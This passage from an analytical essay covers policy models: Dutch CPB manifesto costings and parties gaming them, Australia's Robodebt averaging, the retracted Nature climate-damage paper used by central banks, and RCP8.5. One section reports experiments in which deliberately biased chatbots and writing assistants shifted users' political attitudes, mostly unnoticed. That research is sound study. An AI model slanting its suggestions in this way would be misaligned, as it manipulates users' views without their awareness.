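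CPB also leaves out things it can't assess within a costing. Its account of the investment climate omits the speed of permits, the overloaded electricity grid and other factors it considers very important, and its purchasing power figures omit subsidies for heat pumps and home insulation. CPB says so in its explanatory chapter, but a party leader can hold up the arrows in a debate without mentioning these omissions.

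### What a party can submit

CPB costs only some of what parties promise voters. In the 2021 edition, measures had to be permanent unless they were temporary by nature, so a party could not freely submit a one-off investment. CPB made an exception for up to €20 billion, as an alternative to an existing national growth fund, and interviewees found the amount arbitrary. One party left out a temporary measure because it thought the rules forbade it, then saw CPB accept the same measure from another party. In 2023 CPB counted only measures worth more than €200 million (CPB, 2023), up from €100 million in 2021. It excludes measures that need agreement at European level.

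CPB also helps to supply the policy options that parties choose from. Between elections, it and the other Dutch planning bureaus publish studies of possible measures and their estimated effects. Of the roughly 550 measures in these studies, more than a third appeared in the parties' 2021 packages. This overlap doesn't show whether parties chose the measures because CPB had already estimated their effects or because they were good ideas that the parties would have had anyway.

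Jaspers (2025) complains in an opinion column, *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau*, that the system punishes real innovation because nobody can cost radical measures. The complaint has some merit, since CPB itself says that most of its models rest on past data and suit limited changes to current policy, and that uncertainty grows as a plan departs further from that policy. But Jaspers overstates the difficulty. In 2025 three parties proposed replacing most of the Dutch system of tax credits and benefits, and CPB costed all three plans.

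The way CPB reported those plans may matter more. It found that they would simplify the system but weaken the incentive to do paid work. CPB showed the effect on hours worked with an arrow, on a scale with numerical thresholds for each step, but described the effect on simplicity only in the text. This puts a party that cares more about simplicity than about hours worked at a disadvantage, even if CPB is right about both effects.

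### Designing policies for the model

Several interviewees told Overvest and colleagues that they saw a risk of "gaming", in which a party adjusts its measures to get better results from the models. According to the evaluation, this can be a good thing. If a model describes the economy adequately, a party that changes its tax plan until the model shows more employment has found a better plan. Gaming does harm only when a party exploits something unrealistic in the model. CPB says it checks for such weaknesses and corrects them, and that this was part of the reason it reported long-term effects in words and arrows in 2021.

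That is a reasonable answer, but it depends on the models being adequate for every measure a party might choose. CPB can correct only the weaknesses it knows about, and parties have a strong incentive to find the rest. Before the 2021 election, seven parties had large packages costed in advance.

Gaming can also make policy more complicated. Suppose a table of purchasing power shows that single pensioners with a small private pension will lose 0.2 per cent next year. A government that wants no minus signs in the table may add a small tax credit for them, and another the next year for a different group. The Dutch politician Pieter Omtzigt has criticised policymaking based on such tables, and in 2019 CPB changed how it presents purchasing power, partly because of this risk.

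The evaluation does not estimate how many measures parties have changed to get better results from the models. It relies on interviews, and parties have little reason to volunteer their own examples.

There is firmer evidence that parties submit plans that differ from the ones they campaign on. In October 2025 the current affairs programme Nieuwsuur compared the manifesto of JA21, a far-right party, with its submission to CPB. DutchNews.nl's *Election watch* (2025) lists some of the differences:

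| | Manifesto | Submission to CPB |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tax | Abolish it | Keep it, but cancel a planned increase |
| Corporate tax | 20% | 22% |
| Housing and infrastructure | €12 billion | €500 million |
| Public broadcasting | Keep two television channels | Abolish it |

Each of these changes makes the government's finances look better. Joost Eerdmans, the party's leader, did not deny the differences. He called the costing "a separate project" and said voters could easily compare it with the manifesto.

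JA21 may not have been alone. Laka's *Inventarisatie van standpunten over kernenergie in de programma's van politieke partijen* (2025), a survey of party positions on nuclear power, found that four parties whose manifestos supported it had cut billions from its funding in the packages they sent to CPB. Laka is an anti-nuclear group with its own interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat the comparison using the published documents.

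Overvest and colleagues had expected journalists and party members to notice such differences, and in JA21's case a journalist did so two weeks before the vote. Such scrutiny limits how far a party can stray from its manifesto unnoticed. The discovery did not obviously hurt JA21, which went from one seat to nine.

### The case for costing

Most of the people Overvest and colleagues interviewed wanted the practice to continue, mainly because it forces parties to be concrete. Without it, a party can promise lower taxes, better hospitals and a smaller debt without showing before the election that the figures add up. CPB also measures every party against the same economic outlook, so no party can balance its budget by assuming faster growth. Negotiators use the lists of measures when they form a coalition, and ministries use them afterwards.

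The coalition talks of 2024 offer some support. Vrij Nederland's *Onderhandelen kost geld (en dus ligt de formatie stil)* (2024) reported that the talks were going badly over money, and that three of the four parties had not had their manifestos costed. It called the trouble unsurprising. But these parties disagreed about a lot and might have got stuck on money even with costed manifestos.

The interviews are not neutral evidence either, because CPB ran the evaluation and all seven parties interviewed had taken part in the costing. CPB also invited the three parties that had declined to take part in the costing, but none of them agreed to an interview.

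CPB's best defence, made in *Charted Choices 2022-2025*, is that the value of the exercise lies in comparing parties rather than in projecting the results of any one manifesto. This defence works well for errors in the baseline. If growth turns out lower than CPB expected, it will be lower for every party, and the differences between them may hardly change.

Comparing the parties works less well when the model is wrong about the effects of particular measures. If Micsim overestimated how much less people work when benefits rise, the error would mainly worsen the results of parties that want to raise benefits, and comparing the parties would not remove it. DutchNews.nl's *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* (2023) reports that some parties called the models neoliberal, and this is roughly the kind of error such critics have in mind. Only evidence on working hours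 can show whether Micsim contains it.

### The 2025 election

The farmers' party BBB had stayed out of the previous costing. Mona Keijzer, one of its politicians, had called it a ridiculous simplification of reality that every party disliked but none dared to leave. BBB took part in 2025, as did NSC, Omtzigt's former party, which had been too new to do so in 2023.

Some parties still refused to take part. The Party for the Animals told NL Times that CPB could not evaluate the party's global vision with its parameters, and DENK said that participating was too much work for a small parliamentary group. The PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party and the leader in the polls, did not answer questions about its reasons.

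According to DutchNews.nl's *How do Dutch political parties aim to boost spending on defence?* (2025), CPB found that almost all of the ten parties planned health cuts to help pay for defence, and that only the VVD's plans would increase poverty. Under those plans, the share of people in poverty would rise from 2.8 per cent to 3.5 per cent by 2030. Frans Timmermans, leader of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, said angrily on television that the VVD would push 150,000 people into poverty, while his own plans would lift 170,000 out of it. Eric van der Burg of the VVD conceded the increase, saying, "We are making different choices."

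CPB added poverty to its costings only in 2023. The VVD wanted to freeze benefits for two years, which would have made poor people poorer whether or not anyone measured it, and it seems good that voters heard about this. But they heard about it as a number that a party leader could use against an opponent. Party leaders had no such number for the electricity grid, although Jaspers says that thousands of companies will have to wait until at least 2030 for a connection.

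Jaspers also points out that both of Timmermans's numbers are differences from a baseline in which 450,000 people are poor in 2030. A bad enough recession could change that total far more than either party's plan would. Timmermans could still fairly say which plan was better for the poor, but not how many poor people there would be.

The PVV suffered no obvious penalty for staying out of the costing. It and the liberal party D66 each won 26 seats, according to *2025 Dutch general election*. D66 then formed a government with the VVD and the Christian Democrats, all of which had taken part. *Analyse Coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026), by CPB and the environmental planning bureau PBL, also costs their coalition agreement. The agreement raises the health insurance deductible, a measure that the VVD and the Christian Democrats had both submitted before the election.

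### Robodebt

Dutch political parties can refuse to have their plans costed, but Australian welfare recipients could not opt out of Robodebt, the scheme their government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits.

Australian law bases a person's benefit for each fortnight on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's data showed only how much an employer had paid someone over a year, or over whatever part of the year the employer had entered. Centrelink, the benefits agency, divided that total evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. The question of what someone earned in each fortnight thus became what they earned in an average fortnight, which a computer could calculate without Centrelink asking anyone for more information.

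Take a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and draws benefits for the other 13. Her annual income is A$26,000, and dividing by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight. To see what happens next, suppose that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and that it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100. (These rules are simpler than the real ones.)

| | While working | While on benefits |
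|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | did not claim | A$100 |

She correctly reported earning nothing and received the right benefit. Based on the average, she appears to have received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, so Centrelink asks her for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

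The annual total and the division are both correct, but the result matches her actual fortnightly income only if she earned the same amount every fortnight. This may be close enough to true for someone with a steady part-time job. But people often claim benefits because they have lost work or have irregular hours, so the assumption was especially likely to be false for the people Centrelink applied it to.

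Averaging does not work even for someone who claims all year, unless their earnings stay within a range where the benefit falls by the same amount for each extra dollar. If the woman had claimed in all 26 fortnights, she would have been due A$550 in 13 of them and nothing in the rest, or A$7,150 in total. Averaging her income gives A$100 in each fortnight, or A$2,600. The totals differ because a benefit cannot fall below zero, so high earnings in some fortnights do not reduce the benefit due in others.

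### Who had to prove the debt

Centrelink had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. When the two didn't match, an officer would normally investigate and could ask the employer for pay records. The agency handled about 20,000 of these cases a year. By late 2016, the automated system was sending up to 20,000 letters a week.

The letters asked people to confirm or correct their income. If they did not reply, or could not produce evidence, Centrelink used the average. Some of the earnings dated back to 2010–11, and people had to find payslips from employers that might no longer exist. The law required the government to establish that a debt existed, but in practice Centrelink charged people who had lost their payslips whatever debt the average implied. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, criticised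 this shift in the burden of proof in its 2023 report.

Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised the department that averaging did not fit the legislation. Nevertheless, the proposal that ministers considered in 2015, which Holmes found to be misleading, said that no new law was necessary and did not explain that the scheme would rely on averaging.

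Later warnings also had little effect. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions, ruled several times that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, which would have put the question to a higher authority, and it kept pursuing other people's debts. In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave the department draft advice that averaging was unlawful in most cases, but the department never asked for a final version. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that it had no legal basis for this. A week or so later it conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student, in the Federal Court.

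In 2021 the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy said the scheme had raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund the money and to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval. That would bring the compensation to A$587 million, not counting the refunds.

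Robodebt is an extreme case, and averaging was not the only cause. The budget already included the savings that the scheme was supposed to produce, so anyone who questioned the method was also questioning the budget. Some officials knew about the legal problem and kept quiet, and a better model would not have fixed that. But averaging made it easier to continue the scheme, because each case ended with a precise sum next to a person's name, and staff could process it without considering what the law required them to determine.

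### AI assistants and the options people consider

An official who asks a chatbot for five ways to cut hospital waiting times will get five, and the next meeting will probably discuss those five. CPB publishes a list of what its models leave out, but nobody does this for the chatbot's answer. Nieuwsuur could catch JA21 because the party had written a manifesto first, whereas an official who begins with the chatbot often has no earlier document to compare its answer with.

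In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which some participants brainstormed with ChatGPT and others without it. In 37 of 45 comparisons, the ChatGPT users' ideas were less varied. One task was to invent a toy that used a brick and a fan. Nine ChatGPT users, working separately, gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

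In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser describe an experiment with about 300 writers of very short stories. Some writers could ask an AI for up to five ideas, and readers rated their stories about 8 per cent more novel than those of unassisted writers. But the AI-assisted stories were also more alike, by roughly a tenth on the researchers' measure. A person who needs one decent story therefore gains from the AI's help, but an institution that wants to consider a wide range of options may lose, especially if every department asks the same chatbot.

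A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people ideas for unusual uses of everyday objects, then asked them for one of their own. Some people saw only ideas from earlier participants, and others saw a mixture that included ideas from ChatGPT. Seeing many AI ideas did not change how creative people's own ideas were, but it made the ideas more diverse as a group. Seeing only a few AI ideas did not increase diversity.

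The results may disagree because the experiments were designed differently. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants read a few examples and then had to think for themselves, while ChatGPT users in the other experiments could leave the thinking to the model. If that explains the disagreement, starting from an AI's suggestions and going no further is more dangerous than just reading them. This is a guess, and tasks involving toys and unusual uses for a brick are very different from problems like hospital waiting times.

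### AI assistants and the views people write down

In an experiment for *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to divide a city's spare funds between services such as education and public safety. The participants then discussed the choice with a chatbot and could change their minds. The researchers had instructed some chatbots to lean left, some to lean right and some to stay neutral. People who talked to a slanted chatbot moved towards its slant, even when it was opposed to their own party. Those who knew more about AI moved somewhat less.

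Other researchers have studied writing assistants, which suggest how to finish a sentence but don't argue with the user. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant favoured one side were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote without help. Some of this could be laziness, since accepting a suggestion is quicker than typing. But participants' own opinions had also shifted when they were surveyed afterwards.

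Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). The topics included the death penalty and standardised tests in schools. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased. Reading similar arguments as ordinary text shifted attitudes less than receiving them as suggestions while writing. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

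The last result suggests that an institution may not be able to solve the problem by putting a notice on the screen. However, the researchers in all three studies deliberately biased their assistants. They showed that a slanted assistant can influence people who write about a subject for a few minutes, but they didn't measure how slanted ordinary assistants are or how long the effect lasts. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. An official who has worked on prisons for ten years may be harder to influence, or she may accept more suggestions because she has many other memos to write.

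The results can be more reassuring when the assistant's task is to inform. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). Some participants researched political issues with a chatbot, and others searched the internet. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between the groups, whichever model or instructions the chatbot used. But the researchers had chosen the issues and statements in advance, so the trials could not have detected a chatbot that kept an issue from coming up.

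## What happens when other institutions build on a model's result?

A bank that wants to know what climate change might cost it rarely builds its own climate model. It can instead download a scenario from a network of central banks. The network took its estimate of economic damage from an academic paper, which relied on income figures from many statistical agencies. Each user has to trust the earlier work because nobody has time to redo all of it. The paper was retracted in December 2025, 13 months after the central banks adopted its results.

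### How the paper reached 19 per cent

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature* in April 2024. They projected that by about 2050 incomes would be 19 per cent lower than without further climate change, with a likely range of 11 to 29 per cent. They put the loss at $38 trillion a year, about six times the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C. They called the loss a commitment because it hardly depended on future emissions, with the results for high and low emissions not clearly separating until 2049.

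If the world economy grew by 3 per cent a year for 25 years, it would reach 2.09 times its present size. A loss of 19 per cent would reduce that to 1.70 times, so people would not be poorer than they are now.

To get from weather to income, Kotz and colleagues needed a damage function, an equation that converts changes in the climate into changes in economic output. Nobody can derive one from physics, so economists estimate it from the past:

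1. They collected yearly output for regions within countries, about 20 per country on average, and matched it with weather records. These covered average temperature, temperature variability, total rain, the number of wet days and extreme daily rainfall.
2. They used regression, a method for finding the equation that best fits the data, to relate each region's economic growth to changes in its weather. They included the weather of up to ten earlier years, so that a hot 2005 could still affect growth in 2012.
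3. They fed climate models' simulations of future weather into the fitted equation and added up the effects on growth.

Weather explains little of the variation in growth. According to Schötz (2025), a *Matters Arising* critique published in Nature in August 2025, the equation accounts for 25.5 per cent of the variation without weather variables and 29.1 per cent with all of them. Such a small difference is unsurprising, since growth also depends on wars, oil prices and governments, but it is easy to mistake noise for an effect this small.

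### From the paper to the central banks

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios so that its members and the banks they supervise can study climate risk using the same assumptions. In November 2024, it adopted the new damage function for Phase V, the fifth edition of its long-term scenarios. The previous function used only average temperature.

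The change sharply raised the NGFS's estimates of lost world output in 2050. In its overview of Phase V, the NGFS (2024) put the loss at 7 per cent, up from 2 per cent, if countries reach net zero emissions by then, and at 15 per cent, up from 5 per cent, if they keep their current policies. The network's chair, Sabine Mauderer, said in the NGFS (2024) announcement that it had "significantly improved the accuracy of physical risk assessments".

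Those comparisons understate how much the function changed. The NGFS thought the old function was likely to underestimate losses, so it used pessimistic settings to produce the 5 per cent figure. It switched to median settings with the new function, which produced the 15 per cent figure.

Most of the increase came from the lagged effects, according to the NGFS. A central bank that used the new figures therefore relied heavily on the claim that bad weather holds back growth for years afterwards.

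The NGFS did warn of a wide confidence interval, and said it had left out long-term adaptation, migration and tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes drastically. However, the paper's adoption into the scenario was less of an independent check than it might appear, because PIK belongs to the group of research institutes that develops the scenarios, and Wenz had also co-written the paper behind the old damage function. This was not improper, since few people do such work, but a central banker could easily have counted the paper and the scenario as two separate opinions.

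### Did it reach stress tests?

In a climate stress test, a supervisor asks banks to work out their losses in a given scenario. A bank might take a 15 per cent fall in output from one model, use a second to estimate the resulting unemployment, and use a third to estimate how many borrowers would default.

Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) is right that the study reached many central banks, because it was part of their shared scenarios. The study's effect on stress tests is much less clear. The supervisors' tests listed in the consultancy Forvis Mazars' guide, *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, all used Phases II to IV, which came before the new function. In *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* (2025), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. wrote that the paper had a potential financial impact on just about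 everyone. The word "potential" matters because a bank may have used Phase V in its own planning without any supervisor having set capital requirements by it.

Other organisations used the paper directly. *Turns Out Major Climate Study Peddled by Media Relied on Bunk Data*, an article on the conservative news site The Daily Signal, reports that the US Congressional Budget Office cited the paper in December 2024. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) describes the world economy as "on track to an income reduction of 11–29% by 2050", figures that match the paper's. That sentence keeps the uncertainty range but omits that the reduction is relative to a world without further climate change, so a doctor reading it could reasonably think that incomes would fall below today's.

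### Uzbekistan

Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, of Stanford University, tested the paper by rerunning its analysis with one country removed at a time. Removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss from 19 to 6 per cent in 2050, and from 62 to 23 per cent in 2100, according to The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*. Removing any other country changed the results only slightly, The Daily Herald reports.

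The data wrongly showed Uzbekistan's economy collapsing by about 90 per cent in 2000 and rebounding by about 90 per cent a decade later. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to the figures for 1995 to 1999, which were mistakenly converted at market exchange rates instead of purchasing power rates. Purchasing power rates adjust for what money can buy locally. The figures from 2000 onwards came from a different source, so the data changed abruptly that year.

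One small economy could affect a projection for the whole world so much because a standard regression minimizes the sum of squared errors. Missing by 90 percentage points therefore counts 900 times as much as missing by 3, and the fitted equation ends up closer to the extreme values. If the weather in Uzbekistan happened to be unusual around the same time, some of the imaginary collapse would show up as an effect of the weather.

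Kotz and colleagues had published their data and code, so anyone could have repeated the Stanford test. Peer reviewers had approved the paper without catching the error. The central banks in the NGFS employ a great many economists who know how to drop a country from a regression, but perhaps each of them assumed that somebody else had done it. (Whether an organisation's own rules ought to require such a test is a question for the later section on quality assurance.)

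### Twenty regions are not twenty countries

Christof Schötz, who also works at PIK, found a problem that would remain even if every figure were correct. Kotz and colleagues had increased their number of observations by splitting countries into regions, but regions of the same country tend to have good and bad years together. Schötz found that the variation left unexplained by the equation had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Kotz and colleagues had treated the regions as unrelated when they calculated uncertainty.

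A formula from survey statistics gives an idea of what this does. If n observations all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as this number of independent observations:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this calculation, 20 regions with a correlation of 0.65 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent regions. That is not an estimate for the paper itself, because the effect on a regression also depends on how the weather varies between regions. But splitting a country into 20 parts does not provide 20 times as much evidence.

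When Schötz allowed for the correlation, average temperature no longer had a statistically significant effect on growth. The year in which high and low emissions produce clearly different losses moved from 2049 to after 2100. He also found that the many years of lagged weather, which had caused most of the NGFS's increase, were hard to justify. His results show that this analysis could not distinguish climate change's effect on the economy from chance, but they don't show that climate change is harmless to the economy.

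### The revision and the retraction

The authors broadly accepted both criticisms. They corrected the Uzbek figures, removed growth rates that spanned two data sources, added a term to control for trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. They compared the new results with the old in PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) and in the institute's answers to questions:

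| Projection for mid-century | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Central income loss | 18.8% (reported as 19%) | 17.4% (reported as 17%) |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Yearly loss | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Loss compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C | 6 times | 5 times |

Nature decided that the changes were too substantial for a correction. The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, took full responsibility for the oversight, and said they would submit a new version for peer review.

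The revised central figure is much closer to the original than to the 6 per cent that remained when the Stanford team removed Uzbekistan. This is possible because the authors kept the country, with corrected data, and changed other parts of the analysis. They say that removing Uzbekistan from the revised analysis gives an estimate inside their main range, but this is only mildly reassuring because that range runs from 6 to 31 per cent.

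Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not resolved his criticism either. He thinks that regions move together because they share an economy, and that distance matters little. The authors replied that the correlations weakened with distance, and PIK says there was very little correlation beyond 500 km.

Schötz's figures suggest how both sides could believe this. Within a country, regions more than 1,000 km apart have an average correlation of 0.66, almost the same as the 0.65 for closer ones. But most distant pairs of regions are in different countries, where the average is close to zero, so correlation seems to fade with distance when all pairs are taken together. A 500 km limit treats Moscow and Vladivostok as unrelated, although they have the same currency, government and dependence on oil. Unless the revised equation has removed these correlations, which seems unlikely,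 Schötz is right and even the range of 6 to 31 per cent is too narrow.

### Too high or too low?

PIK maintains that the core findings hold: damages by mid-century are still substantial, still exceed the cost of cutting emissions, and still fall most heavily on poor regions. The best independent support is EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* (2026), which makes its own estimates from different data, without the Uzbek error. It finds losses of the same order of magnitude and notes that earlier work by Hsiang, one of the Stanford critics, also found large losses. This is good evidence that climate change will do serious economic damage, but weaker evidence for any particular number, because even 6 and 31 per cent are roughly the same order of magnitude.

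Some critics think the NGFS figures are much too high. Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, argued that the paper had added up the effects of past weather over too many years without letting them fade. The institute's members would benefit from lower estimates of climate risk, but Schötz, who has no such interest, also objected to the number of lags. Pielke (2025), in *Too Big to Fail*, also objected that the projections relied on RCP8.5, the highest of the emissions pathways in the IPCC's 2013 assessment. This is a fair objection to the 62 per cent loss in 2100. It matters much less for the losses in 2050, when the paper's high and low pathways still gave similar results. The NGFS's own current-policies scenario also has warming of about 3 °C by 2100, well below what RCP8.5 usually produces.

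Others think the figures are much too low. Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions* (2025) calculates that, even with the new function, the NGFS projects that the world economy will grow by 2.65 per cent a year as warming reaches 3 °C. The think tank objects that economists extend a relationship from about 40 years of data over the next 75, although the climate will leave the range those data cover. It quotes an actuary, Sandy Trust, who compared the NGFS approach to assessing the Titanic's risk from an iceberg without considering that the ship could sink. Sixty-eight climate scientists contributed to a later report by Carbon Tracker and the University of Exeter. Its lead author told Common Dreams (*Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis*, 2026) that current models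 systematically underestimate damages.

These complaints are compatible. Kotz and colleagues may have overestimated how much past weather reduced growth, and the future may still bring damage unlike any in the past. The errors would then partly cancel, but nobody knows their relative sizes, so a bank can't make its estimate reliable by assuming they are equal.

### "Not forecasts"

The NGFS posted its first notice about the problem on 22 August 2025. It told users that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results" and that the new version had yet to be peer reviewed. "Limited" is a fair description of the change from 19 to 17 per cent, but hardly of the fall in the lower end of the range from 11 to 6 per cent. The description was also the authors' own assessment of their error, and Schötz disagreed with it.

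In November the NGFS (2025) dropped that phrase and listed which outputs depended on the paper. These included every result from its main economic model that covered physical damage, but not the short-term scenarios or the results that covered only the costs of moving to cleaner energy. The list, which many organisations would struggle to produce, let a bank find out exactly which of its numbers had a problem.

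On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) told users to be aware of it when applying Phase V. It said its scenarios "are not forecasts, but are accessible tools intended to illustrate plausible pathways", and repeated that neither it nor its members accepted liability for anyone's reliance on the scenarios.

The statement is true, but it answers a different criticism. It would be a good reply to someone who complained that countries will not keep their current policies until 2050, because a scenario is not a prediction that they will. But Schötz and the Stanford team were criticising the estimate of how much a given amount of warming would lower output. That estimate can be wrong whether or not the scenario comes true. It is also hard to see what the chair meant by improved accuracy in 2024 if the figures were only illustrations.

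Pielke argues that the only proper response to the retraction is to ignore the Phase V results altogether. That goes too far for the outputs that never used the retracted paper, but seems about right for the rest. The NGFS could have told users to go back to the Phase IV damage estimates for the time being. Those estimates have faults too, but nobody has retracted them. Instead, the NGFS left each bank to decide what to do, although Global Credit Data's *NGFS Climate Scenarios Q&A* warns that users often don't know the assumptions behind the scenarios.

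Some users want a forecast anyway. EDHEC Climate Institute has assigned probabilities to the NGFS scenarios to calculate an expected loss for each region. This is sensible for an investor, who has to settle on a single price for a building today. But averaging over the scenarios removes only the assumption about policy, and the expected loss still depends on the damage function.

The NGFS has promised new scenarios with an updated method by the end of 2026 and has set up an independent scientific committee to advise on future editions. There was no sign of the update by early October 2026, and PIK's project page, *NGFS VI (BdF)*, still describes it as future work.

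### How conditions compound

Suppose that a bank's estimate of its loan losses requires four things. The income data must be right, the regression must separate weather from everything else, the past relationship must continue in a hotter world, and the bank's own model must correctly turn lower output into defaults. Suppose also that each has a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others. (These are invented numbers, and generous ones for the regression.) The chance that all four hold is:

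0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

If a conclusion depends on four links, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, there is about a 34 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. With seven links, that chance rises to 52 per cent.

The links may not be independent, but the bank can still say that the chance of all four holding is between 60 and 90 per cent. It is 60 per cent if only one link ever fails at a time, and could be as high as 90 per cent if they tend to fail together. The bank would still have to use the total-probability formula from the opening section to allow for results that turn out roughly right despite a broken link.

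Publishing a confidence interval at each step does not solve this. The NGFS showed an interval around its new losses, but that interval was for the new damage function. PIK has since accepted that the paper understated its uncertainty, so even a user who considered the whole interval would have been overconfident.

### RCP8.5

People can read a claim into an emissions scenario that its designers did not make. According to RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a post on a blog by climate scientists, the pathways' designers wanted a set that covered 99 per cent of the scenarios already published, so RCP8.5 had to be near the top of that range. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the Earth would be absorbing by 2100. But many scientists and journalists called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which sounds like what will happen if nobody does anything.

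Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this label in a 2020 comment in Nature. They argued that RCP8.5 required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which exceeded some estimates of recoverable coal, and that people should stop presenting it as the likely outcome. Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied in PNAS later that year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had been within 1 per cent of the pathway. They also considered RCP8.5 the best match up to mid-century under existing and announced policies.

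The agreement up to 2020 is weak evidence, because the pathways had had little time to diverge. The claim about mid-century is more important, and Hausfather and Peters disputed it because energy agencies expected fossil fuel emissions to grow far more slowly than in RCP8.5. Schwalm and colleagues had a better case for using RCP8.5 to study the next few decades of warming than for calling it business as usual for the whole century. The business-as-usual label still had defenders in 2021, including two senior scientists, quoted in Pielke's *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (2026), who called it "100% accurate".

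In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which sets out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. They wrote that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. Their new high scenario requires a deep break with current trends. Even so, the IAMC, a consortium of modellers, warns in its summary, *Scenarios for CMIP7*, that warming could exceed 4 °C by 2100, because it is uncertain how strongly the climate will respond. The lowest scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5 °C throughout.

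According to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026), President Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" But projections aren't wrong just because the scenario they were run on has become implausible. Pielke concludes that RCP8.5 and its successor describe "impossible futures", which is a stronger claim than that they are implausible. He also disputes that cheap renewables and policy made the scenarios implausible.

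RealClimate is right that the change is a routine update to the modelling, but calling it only that is too lenient on the people who used RCP8.5. Even when a study of crop losses under RCP8.5 is sound, its press release can mislead farmers by presenting those losses as the result of business as usual.

### The executive order

Trump had already taken up the complaint in May 2025, in an executive order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. He criticised federal agencies for using RCP8.5 and described it as a worst case that assumed the use of more coal than may be recoverable, much as Hausfather and Peters had done. He told agencies to use science that is reproducible, transparent and open about its errors and uncertainty. Agencies may rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary scenarios only if the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise relevant to the decision.

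The campaign group Stand Up for Science organised an open letter against the order, which thousands of scientists signed. They objected mainly to the enforcement and had little quarrel with reproducibility or transparency. Each agency must give a senior appointee the power to correct scientific information and to refer employees for discipline. A politically appointed official could cite ordinary uncertainty to reject a finding that the government dislikes.

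The order is right that agencies should not present RCP8.5 as the expected future. But an engineer designing a sea wall has to study highly unlikely water levels, because those are the ones that would flow over it. The exception for relevant scenarios should cover her work, though if someone complains, the appointee decides whether it does.

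## How readily do people follow advice from an AI system?

A bank economist who receives a loss estimate from the NGFS can accept it, ignore it or move their own view part of the way towards it, and a doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis has the same choices. Researchers have studied such choices for decades, and their results seem to conflict. People have followed a computer's advice and made mistakes they would not have made alone, but they have also rejected advice that was better than their own judgement.

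### Measuring reliance

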